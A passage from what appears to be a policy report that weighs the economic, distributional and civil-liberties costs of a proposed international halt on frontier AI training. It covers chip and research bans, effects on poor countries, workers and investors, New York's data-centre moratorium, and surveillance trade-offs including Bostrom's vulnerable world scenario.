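| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |
| Remote use of AI chips | Open, with monitoring | Open, with monitoring, though members could ban it |

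Chipmaking machines face tighter rules than chips because a factory can supply chips for many years, while a chip becomes outdated in a few. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

For many poor countries, the third row may matter most. The draft classes any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as "advanced". That process dates from around 2011, and chips made with it are common in cars, phones and internet routers. A country that stayed out could need permission to import parts for ordinary electronics.

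Joining looks less burdensome by comparison, because the Executive Council's members would fund the regime. A country with no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have no chips to move and almost nothing to declare, but it would have to accept inspections and ban some research under a treaty it had little say in. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a positive incentive to join. It could be one for a country that would otherwise have trouble buying chips, but a country that can buy them freely today would be joining mainly to keep the access it already has.

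The Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion". If it did, the limit and the ban on chip research would reduce growth in the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are among those countries' most valuable industries. The research ban would partly compensate them by stopping competitors from catching up.

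Since every Council member must approve transfers of chipmaking machines, China could block a Dutch machine on its way to a Taiwanese factory, and the US could block one on its way to Shanghai. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because it probably couldn't sign. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That arrangement would have to give Taiwan a member's trading rights. Otherwise, members would formally be barred from supplying the world's main producer of AI chips.

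### How one cap for everyone can freeze inequality

A uniform cap on training would affect countries unequally because some have already trained models above it. Most of the models that had passed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 were American or Chinese, and people could keep using them. A country that started later couldn't train an equivalent.

Suppose one country has a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft treaty's cap limits a newcomer to a fiftieth of that. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the newcomer could match the older model within the cap after about 3.6 years, since 3^3.6 is roughly 50. But the draft also bans research into better algorithms, so the newcomer might not catch up while the treaty lasts.

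The same could happen with chips. If factories mostly replace worn-out chips, and new chips go to whoever owned the old ones, a country with 1% of the world's compute will still have about 1% decades later. Knowledge might also stay where it is, because the draft forbids members to teach or publish prohibited methods. The ban applies equally to Stanford and the University of Nairobi, but California already has thousands of engineers who know these methods.

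Effoduh and colleagues propose four tests of whether AI's benefits and burdens are fairly divided: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries build their own capacity. The draft does reasonably well on costs but badly on capacity.

Two things make the freeze less severe. Developers have released many large models for anyone to download, so a newcomer can use a model it could never have trained. It could also adapt one, for example to work better in Swahili, using up to 10^22 FLOP without permission or up to 10^23 FLOP with approval.

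Countries would also be unequal without a freeze. In mid-2026 the United Nations warned that AI's rapid spread might widen the gap between them (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). If the leading countries would otherwise have pulled further ahead, a freeze leaves poor countries less far behind, but with worse AI than they would have had. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the better AI would have reached them.

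### Do poorer countries lose most?

Someone could reasonably think that limits on chips and training would hurt poor countries most. These countries have the fewest doctors and teachers, so a cheap AI system that does part of those workers' jobs should help most there. Their people also have the least to fall back on if it doesn't arrive.

If one economic forecast were right, however, halting AI altogether would cost poor countries less than rich ones, even as a share of income. Effoduh and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which developing countries other than China will get only about $1.7 trillion. That is roughly $300 a person, or 6% of average income in those countries. Everyone else, China included, would gain about $5,000 a person, or about 16% of income.

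They are probably wrong. The $15.7 trillion comes from a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC, made years before ChatGPT. The forecast covers all AI, including models that everyone could keep using under a cap, whereas a cap would prevent only the gains that later models add. GDP also doesn't measure health very well. A tool that helps a nurse notice a dangerous pregnancy may save a life but add almost nothing to a country's output.

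It is uncertain whether limits on chips and training would help or hurt developing countries economically. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could reverse decades of gains in these countries by reducing the need for labour, which is what many of them have to sell. If a garment factory in Bangladesh would otherwise have lost its orders to robots in Germany, its workers gain from a delay in AI.

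Poor countries don't need better models to get much of what AI could offer them; existing ones could provide it. In 2022 about 600 million Africans had no electricity, and Effoduh and colleagues report that around 60% of Africans with mobile internet coverage weren't using it. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that heavily indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policy but can still gain a lot by helping businesses adopt AI. The draft's exemption for research on specific applications would also help, and its technical body could approve larger training runs for medical technology.

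This argument is weakest on price. Suppose an AI service costs a clinic $900 a month, and better algorithms would cut that by two-thirds each year, to $100 after two years. A ban on better algorithms would keep the price much closer to $900, which a hospital in Boston could easily afford but a rural clinic in Malawi could not. Effoduh and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which reportedly trained a leading model in 2024 for about $6 million, against around $80 million for a comparable model from Meta. The research that made this possible is close to what the draft would prohibit.

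These losses have to be weighed against a risk that people in poor countries did almost nothing to create but would share equally. If a ten-year halt cost them the whole 6% of income every year, which overstates the loss because existing models would remain, the total would be 0.6 of a year's income. If people value their lives at 180 years of consumption, as Jones assumes for Americans, the halt is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of death by at least a third of a percentage point. Poorer people generally can't spare as large a share of their income for safety. If they value their lives at 60 years of consumption, the halt would have to cut the risk by at least one percentage point.

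By that calculation, most poor countries would gain from a halt if the danger is near the 5% or 10% that many AI researchers estimate and the halt removes a good part of it. But it leaves out the people whom better AI would have kept alive. In poor countries, a larger share of those who die are young, often from diseases that medicine can already treat. New AI might have saved many of them if it had reached them quickly, in which case the halt could cause more deaths than it prevents. They would lose much less from a halt if AI would have taken as long to reach them as electricity has.

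## How a moratorium affects workers, companies and investors

If AI training were halted, some people in each country would lose their jobs or savings, while others would barely be affected. The moratorium that Scher and colleagues drafted forbids new frontier training but lets people keep using existing models. An office that drafts contracts with a 2026 model could keep doing so for decades. Those who would have built, financed or competed with the next model have the most at stake.

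### AI researchers and chip workers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, then raised the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish enough detail. Probably only a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier development. A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the leading AI conferences, and some of them already work on things the draft would allow, such as medical diagnosis.

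Most of the 5,000 would have to change what they work on, because the draft bans research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Few would end up poor. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year because several labs are competing for people who can run huge training jobs, and could earn $250,000 building models for drug discovery. The halt would cost that researcher $750,000 a year, plus any loss in the value of their shares in the lab. Scher and colleagues expect some to become unemployed, which could be dangerous if a country outside the treaty offered them work. They point to a centre founded in 1994 to reduce a similar risk by keeping Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

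The main hardware companies employ about a million people, but that total is a poor guide to how many would lose their jobs. Samsung, Huawei and Intel account for two-thirds of the employees Scher and colleagues counted, and all three make many products besides AI chips. Engineers who design faster AI chips would be affected most, since the draft treaty bans that research too. Factory workers could keep making existing designs, up to any annual limit set by the treaty's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues considered a ban on making any new AI chips, which would put many more factory jobs at risk, but preferred to allow production to continue because the chips are very useful.

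The million doesn't include the people who build and run data centres. Technicians would mostly keep their jobs, because someone has to look after the machines that run existing models. Electricians and builders would be more likely to lose work, since their jobs depend on companies continuing to expand.

### Jobs that depend on the AI boom

AI indirectly supports many other jobs. A start-up that sells software built on an existing model could keep selling it, and would still have plenty of potential customers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Start-ups whose business plans need a much better model would be at greater risk.

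The boom also creates jobs by putting money into the economy. Americans spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that, by the third quarter of 2026, growth in this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and cut the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 170,000 people.

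The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows a similar pattern in official third-quarter figures, with AI investment adding about as much to growth as AI imports subtracted. Furman finds that the stock market boom accompanying the investment matters more, since people spend more when their shares go up. Together, the investment and the boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or half a million people.

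If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. The consultancy Capital Economics also expects an AI pullback to slow the US economy without causing a recession, as long as demand for AI services holds up (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). It thinks Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more, because they supply the equipment.

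These forecasts describe an ordinary slump in investment, and a moratorium could turn out better or worse. Companies could still spend on running existing models, so less construction would stop. But share prices might fall further, because investors could not expect better models for decades. Furman also warns that his numbers come from a single economic model and leave out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are small so far.

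Some people would gain if data-centre construction slowed. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres and their equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% since 2023–24. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres crowded it out. With fewer data centres competing for loans, interest rates should fall a little, and some electricians who lost data-centre work could wire houses instead.

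### Whose jobs a halt might protect

People whose work AI threatens could gain from a halt, and there may be many more of them than AI researchers. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026) projects that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations in the next decade. The number could range from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how fast firms adopt automation. More than 70% of the jobs in decline are in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the workforce, and only about one in seven of the affected workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

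Some evidence suggests that the losses have begun. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying people off, so the people who lost out may be graduates who never got a first office job.

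The study names AI as a possible cause but doesn't show how many of the missing jobs are due to it. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and very few firms could have replaced staff with it, so something else must have started the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. AI could explain more of the later decline. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, judged AI's effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed.

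Call centres are a more direct test because chatbots already answer routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell from a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. In the middle-income countries studied, about half of the workers who leave call centres find other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

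Only the timing links AI to the loss of call-centre jobs in rich countries. In the Philippines, where outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people, the industry is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping overseas call centres expand, as Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. One explanation for both the losses and the growth is that companies are moving calls to cheaper countries while needing fewer people overall. If so, some of the lost jobs moved to the Philippines, and a halt on AI wouldn't bring them back.

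AI may be reducing pay before it reduces employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found no job losses where AI use was heavy, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, and a 24.3% decline among service workers. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI over the same years gives better evidence than a trend alone. But service workers' pay had grown unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of the later slowdown may be the end of that surge.

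A halt would do little to restore jobs already lost to AI, because existing models would keep running. Companies would also keep finding new uses for those models. A halt would therefore offer little protection to someone who answers simple billing questions, since any company can already buy software that does this work. An accountant whose job is too hard for existing models would gain more, because models that can do it might not arrive for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could make dealing with mass unemployment a condition for ending the halt. They think some people would support a halt for that reason even if they don't fear AI itself.

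### Shareholders, lenders and pension savers

Share prices already include the profits investors expect from models not yet trained, so shareholders would lose money as soon as a halt looked likely. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, according to Furman. Those seven have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

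A moratorium would hurt some AI companies more than others. A chip designer would lose orders. A frontier lab would lose future revenue, but it would save on training and be protected from rivals releasing better models. The lab might keep much of its value if investors are paying mostly for its current sales, but not if they are betting on superintelligence. Outsourcing companies that people expected chatbots to put out of business might even gain value.

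Under the draft treaty, inspectors could slow the connections between a data centre's chips so that the chips could run models but not train them, which would make them less valuable to rent. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off but would still have to pay interest on any loan used to buy them.

Lenders have become much more exposed to AI in 2026. The Bank of England estimates that the big technology companies that run the largest data centres will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Under a moratorium, Amazon or Microsoft could probably repay their bonds from their other businesses, but a small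 company that borrowed to build one data centre for one AI lab might not be able to.

In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI lab that spends the money on the company's chips. If a halt hurt the lab, the chip company would lose a customer and the value of its investment. The Bank wasn't considering a moratorium, and it found that the British financial system had coped well with recent swings in AI shares. But it worries that trouble in one part of the system now spreads more easily to others. A sudden halt would cause trouble in several parts at once. A halt would be safer for lenders if it were announced long in advance, or if it began before companies had borrowed so much.

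Most of the losses on shares would fall on rich people. Federal Reserve data show that the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside workplace pensions, while the poorer half own about 1%. Pension savers have smaller amounts at stake but may need the money more. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that has a third of its money in AI companies would lose about $17,000 if those companies lost half their value. A 30-year-old has decades to make that up, but someone who retires next year may have to sell at the lower price.

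### Data-centre moratoria in the United States

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, though its purpose is to protect electricity bills and the environment, not to reduce risk from AI. The state will issue no new environmental permits for up to a year while it writes common standards, unless the application was already complete, according to the governor's announcement (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). The pause covers data centres above 50 megawatts (The Real Deal, *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction*, 2026), which is about as much power as 40,000 American homes use.

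New York's legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium when Hochul used an executive order to pause large data centers for a year (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). In Washington State, environmental justice groups want a moratorium to protect vulnerable communities, while Governor Bob Ferguson prefers stricter rules (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

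Opponents of New York's data centre moratorium include many of the people who would build the data centres. New York contractors attacked the order on the day Hochul signed it (Thibault (2026), in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*), and business groups warned that it could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Aracich (2026), who leads Long Island's council of building-trades unions, argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* that New York already had safeguards and that the pause put Long Island at a disadvantage. AI companies and their backers have organised too. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reports that the three companies' group has the first aim of stopping states from blocking data centres.

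Unions disagree about data centres because their members have different jobs. An electrician may earn a good wage for two years building a data centre, while an office worker may lose a job to the models it runs. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly taking opposite sides. The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026) reports that some unions in the state want more data centres and others want a moratorium. The organiser Stephen Lerner has urged the whole labour movement to oppose data centres in *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (republished by Portside, 2026).

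A compromise is possible. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes a group of building-trades unions and businesses that is asking for "common-sense" regulation. Hochul's plan tells towns to favour union-level wages, local hiring and apprenticeships when they negotiate with developers. If that works, New York's construction workers may get better data-centre jobs, though fewer of them.

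Nobody seems to have measured the order's effects on jobs or wages. The order is less than five months old, and construction on many of the projects it stopped wouldn't have started yet. The best available figure is the $10 billion in the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That probably overstates the loss, because developers often propose more data centres than they build, and some of the halted projects may go ahead in New York later.

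Others may move. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) reports that big technology companies are still pursuing multibillion-dollar data centres despite the restrictions in some states. If a project moves from Buffalo to Ohio, the work goes to Ohio's builders instead of New York's. A company couldn't avoid a worldwide halt on training by moving, but it could still build data centres to run existing models, which New York's order stops. A builder might therefore prefer the worldwide halt, while an AI researcher would much prefer New York's order.

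### Where the money from one cancelled data centre would have gone

Suppose a company plans a $1 billion data centre in New York, mainly for training, and cancels it before construction starts. The split between equipment and building below is invented, but the import shares come from Furman.

| Spending | Total | Goes on imports | Stays in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, including AI chips | $700 million | $630 million | $70 million |
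| Communications equipment | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Construction | $200 million | $20 million | $180 million |
| All | $1 billion | $730 million | $270 million |

Suppose $80 million of the construction money would have employed 400 site workers for two years, at $100,000 a year each. Their loss is smaller than $80 million, because most of them will find other work. If half start an equally good job at once and the rest are out of work for six months, they lose $10 million in total. The town also misses out on perhaps 50 permanent jobs running the data centre. At the same ratios, the $10 billion of projects in New York would have employed 4,000 site workers for two years.

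What happens to the $730 million of imports depends on why the company cancelled. If it cancelled because of New York's moratorium, another data centre will probably buy the chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea will lose almost nothing. If it cancelled because of a worldwide halt, there may be no other buyer, in which case the factories and the American chip designer lose the sale.

New York exempts large data centres from sales tax, so cancelling this one may cost the state nothing in sales tax. Hochul wants to repeal the exemption. If she succeeds, the state and its local governments would lose about $64 million from a cancellation like this one, since sales tax is about 8% and the equipment costs $800 million. The town would also lose property tax. At 1% a year on a $200 million building, that is $2 million a year, or $200 for each person in a town of 10,000.

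Investors lose both money already spent and profits they expected. Say the company has spent $30 million on land and design, and gets $10 million back by selling the land. If it expected the finished data centre to be worth $1.1 billion, $100 million more than its total cost, its shareholders also lose that expected profit, so they are $120 million worse off. If the shares are spread like those of American households in general, the wealthiest tenth bear over $100 million of that loss. Lenders lose nothing, because the company hasn't yet borrowed the $600 million it had planned to.

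A halt that came after the data centre opened would cost investors far more. The company and everyone else with chips built for training would have to rent them out for running existing models, which would push rents down. If the data centre's value fell by half, to $550 million, it would be worth less than the $600 million debt. The shareholders would lose their entire $500 million stake, and if the company had no other assets, the lenders would lose $50 million. A pension fund that held a tenth of the debt would lose $5 million.

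## How monitoring and surveillance burden privacy and freedom

These measures can reduce people's privacy and freedom without costing them money. A register of AI chips would mainly affect the organisations that own large clusters. Checks on data centres could affect anyone who uses an AI service, and in the most extreme scenario everyone on Earth would wear a camera.

### Registering chips and interviewing researchers

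The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require each government to register the location, serial numbers and connections of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Owners would need approval to move AI chips, and could destroy a broken one only with an inspector watching. Few individuals own that many chips, so most of this burden would fall on companies and universities. The search for hidden chips would intrude more on private life, because governments would go through sales records, question data-centre technicians and pay informants.

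Interviews are more personal. American and Chinese officials would question people who have worked on banned topics or now work on related ones, and would track where they work. They could also place auditors inside some organisations. These measures could cover anywhere from the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies to the 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a researcher's own government could send someone to observe their interview, but the treaty's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered. A Chinese dissident doing AI research in Toronto might therefore have to tell a Chinese official where they work and what they work on. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution and loss of their visas, and would offer them asylum, but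 a dissident with no violation to report would not qualify.

### Secret research and free speech

Treaty members would have to stop anyone in their country from funding, teaching, supervising or publishing prohibited research. The technical body could at any time change which research was prohibited. Researchers could ask what was prohibited, but those who expected the rules to change might avoid a whole topic.

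The closest precedent is American nuclear law. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it unless the government decides otherwise. Even a physicist who works out a bomb design alone from library books is not allowed to share it.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would infringe free speech. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case, *United States v. The Progressive*, so the Supreme Court never decided whether born-secret law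 is constitutional.

Morland believed that secrecy protected the people who ran the nuclear weapons programme, because a few experts could declare a subject off-limits. A ban on AI research could protect a government in the same way. The government might insist that AI is still too dangerous to end the halt, while outside researchers couldn't publish some of the work that others would need to check that claim.

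Safety research is also hard to separate from the research a ban would cover. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, partly to make AI safer. It also made chatbots much more useful, so a rule against better training methods might have blocked it. Governments have drawn such distinctions badly before. Until 1996, American export rules treated much encryption software as a weapon, which held back private use of the technology that now protects online payments.

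A ban might also fail. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a government that bans nuclear physics because someone has found an easy way to make a bomb. Physicists whose field had been banned would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Others would publish the secret in protest or to impress their colleagues. Leaking an AI secret would be less dangerous, as long as using it took thousands of chips and governments knew where those chips were.

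### Cloud customers and people who use AI services

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, so a register of chip owners doesn't show who is training a model. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, much as banks do when someone opens an account. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring such checks for foreign customers in January 2024.

Enforcing the draft treaty would mean checking even small cloud customers. Oversight starts at 10^22 FLOP, which takes about 2,800 hours on one H100, or $5,600 at $2 an hour. A student who rents one chip for a weekend is far below that, and the checks could in principle spare most people. But a developer could stay under the threshold by training a model partway on one account, saving it, and continuing on another. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to know which accounts belong to the same person, however little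 each account uses.

Inspectors would also verify what the chips in large data centres were doing. Some methods would reveal almost nothing about users, such as slowing the connections between chips, which would largely rule out training. Inspectors might instead rerun a job to confirm that the operator had described it honestly, which is more intrusive because they would need the job's data. That data would include patient records if a hospital had used them to adapt a model. Scher and colleagues want methods that keep such data from inspectors, but they describe the technology for verifying AI use as still at an early stage.

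They would also allow less intrusive checks for military and intelligence data centres, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors, so a spy agency might be able to keep more from the inspectors than a hospital could. They concede that this could weaken support for the treaty if people see it as unfair.

Starting these measures later would probably mean more surveillance. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models couldn't do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to look for training. Models have improved a great deal since then. Once people can use a trained model to do dangerous research, inspectors also have to monitor its use, and may have to read users' requests.

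### Why banning research would spare home computers

The 16-chip limit keeps ordinary computers out of the system, but it only works while training a dangerous model takes many chips. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit after t years to

16 / 3^t

The limit would fall below the computing power of one H100 chip after three years. It would reach a top gaming card from 2025, which has roughly a fifth of an H100's power, after about four years, and a laptop with a hundredth of an H100's power in just under seven.

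Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. China's surveillance in Xinjiang is an example of what such monitoring might involve. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, describes how the Chinese authorities forced people there to install surveillance software on their own devices. They used it alongside cameras, DNA collection and predictive policing to monitor and detain members of a Muslim minority of about 12 million people.

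Scher and colleagues would ban some research rather than monitor people's computers. The ban would put a heavy burden, including any lost income, on perhaps 70,000 researchers. Monitoring would put a lighter burden on each of perhaps two billion computer owners, or nearly 30,000 owners for every researcher. The ban's total burden is smaller unless each researcher would lose as much freedom, on average, as nearly 30,000 monitored owners combined. It probably is smaller, though the researchers might reasonably ask why they should bear it for everyone else.

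But the ban would have to work very well. The table shows how far governments would have to lower the limit if researchers kept making progress in secret or in countries outside the treaty.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (no ban) | 5.3 chips | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
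| 1.1-fold | 14.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 6.2 |

Even if the ban slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the limit would have to fall close to a single gaming card after ten years, and the halt might last for decades. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a secret discovery that large, the limit would immediately have to drop from 16 chips to about two. If research continued despite the ban, governments might end up restricting researchers and monitoring home computers as well.

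### Bostrom's scenario of surveillance for everyone

If anyone with a laptop could build something catastrophic, monitoring chips and researchers would no longer be enough to prevent it. Bostrom's paper is about this kind of world, although most of his examples are nuclear or biological. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

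His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Three features of the present world make it vulnerable:

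- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's argument for surveillance depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Suppose someone discovers how to make a city-destroying weapon from ordinary materials. Threats of punishment won't deter everyone, and people already have the materials at home. The state then has to catch everyone who tries while they are still preparing, which may require watching everybody.

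Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. When the AI finds some, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and other people and AI systems monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. At today's population, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks savings on ordinary crime and policing could plausibly more than cover it.

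The financial cost doesn't include the harm from false alarms. Suppose one person in ten million is planning a mass killing, which is about 820 people worldwide. If the system wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand each year, it accuses 8.2 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one person in 100,000 each year.

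Bostrom warns that universal surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. People who felt they were always being recorded might become blander and more timid. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since nobody could set it up within days of a dangerous discovery. That would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system ready for the first leader willing to abuse it. He gives one reason in favour of stronger surveillance and declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against.

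Surveillance might turn some people into the threats it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression radicalises people. He names this effect after a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. He would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. Still, he defends Bostrom against some critics, pointing out that Bostrom's measures grow with the size of the threat. Neither offers data on how many people surveillance would radicalise.

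Defensive technology might also make universal surveillance unnecessary. Cheap vaccines and better masks could protect people from an engineered virus without monitoring anyone. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which assumes a technology for which such defences come too late or don't work, but it is a reason to think his scenario less likely.

A world government with these powers could also cause the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom's threshold for such a disaster is the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. No government has caused that many deaths, but none has ever ruled the whole world or been able to watch everyone in it.

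### How scrutiny fell on scientists of Chinese origin

Government monitoring of researchers can lead to failed prosecutions. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop China from stealing technology. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, the programme led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin. Several prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

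The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, began its own investigations in 2018, mostly into scientists who hadn't disclosed foreign support. By July 2021, these had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects on American life scientists. It compared how output changed after 2018 for 35,140 who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 and for 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

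The scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2% fewer papers than expected, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. Both declines were larger for Asian scientists in that group. The 214 known targets made up 0.6% of the group, so even if all of them had stopped publishing, that would explain less than half of either decline. Most of the decline therefore came from scientists who are not known to have been investigated. In interviews, several said they had become less willing to start projects with people in China.

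Political pressure explains the decline better than Covid-19 alone. The pandemic is the main complication because it also disrupted work with China, but the decline began in 2019, before it started, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. A Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, reports that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those avoiding grants, 84% feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form.

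Departures of scientists of Chinese descent also rose by 75% after 2018. Some would have left anyway, since the number had been growing since 2010 and Chinese universities were offering good pay and prestige. The survey had no comparison group, and 65% of those who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian hatred, nearly as many as the 67% who blamed government investigations.

Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent* describes a poll of 1,949 scientists of Chinese and non-Chinese descent. About half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with about an eighth of the others. American citizens of Chinese descent were about as afraid as Chinese citizens.

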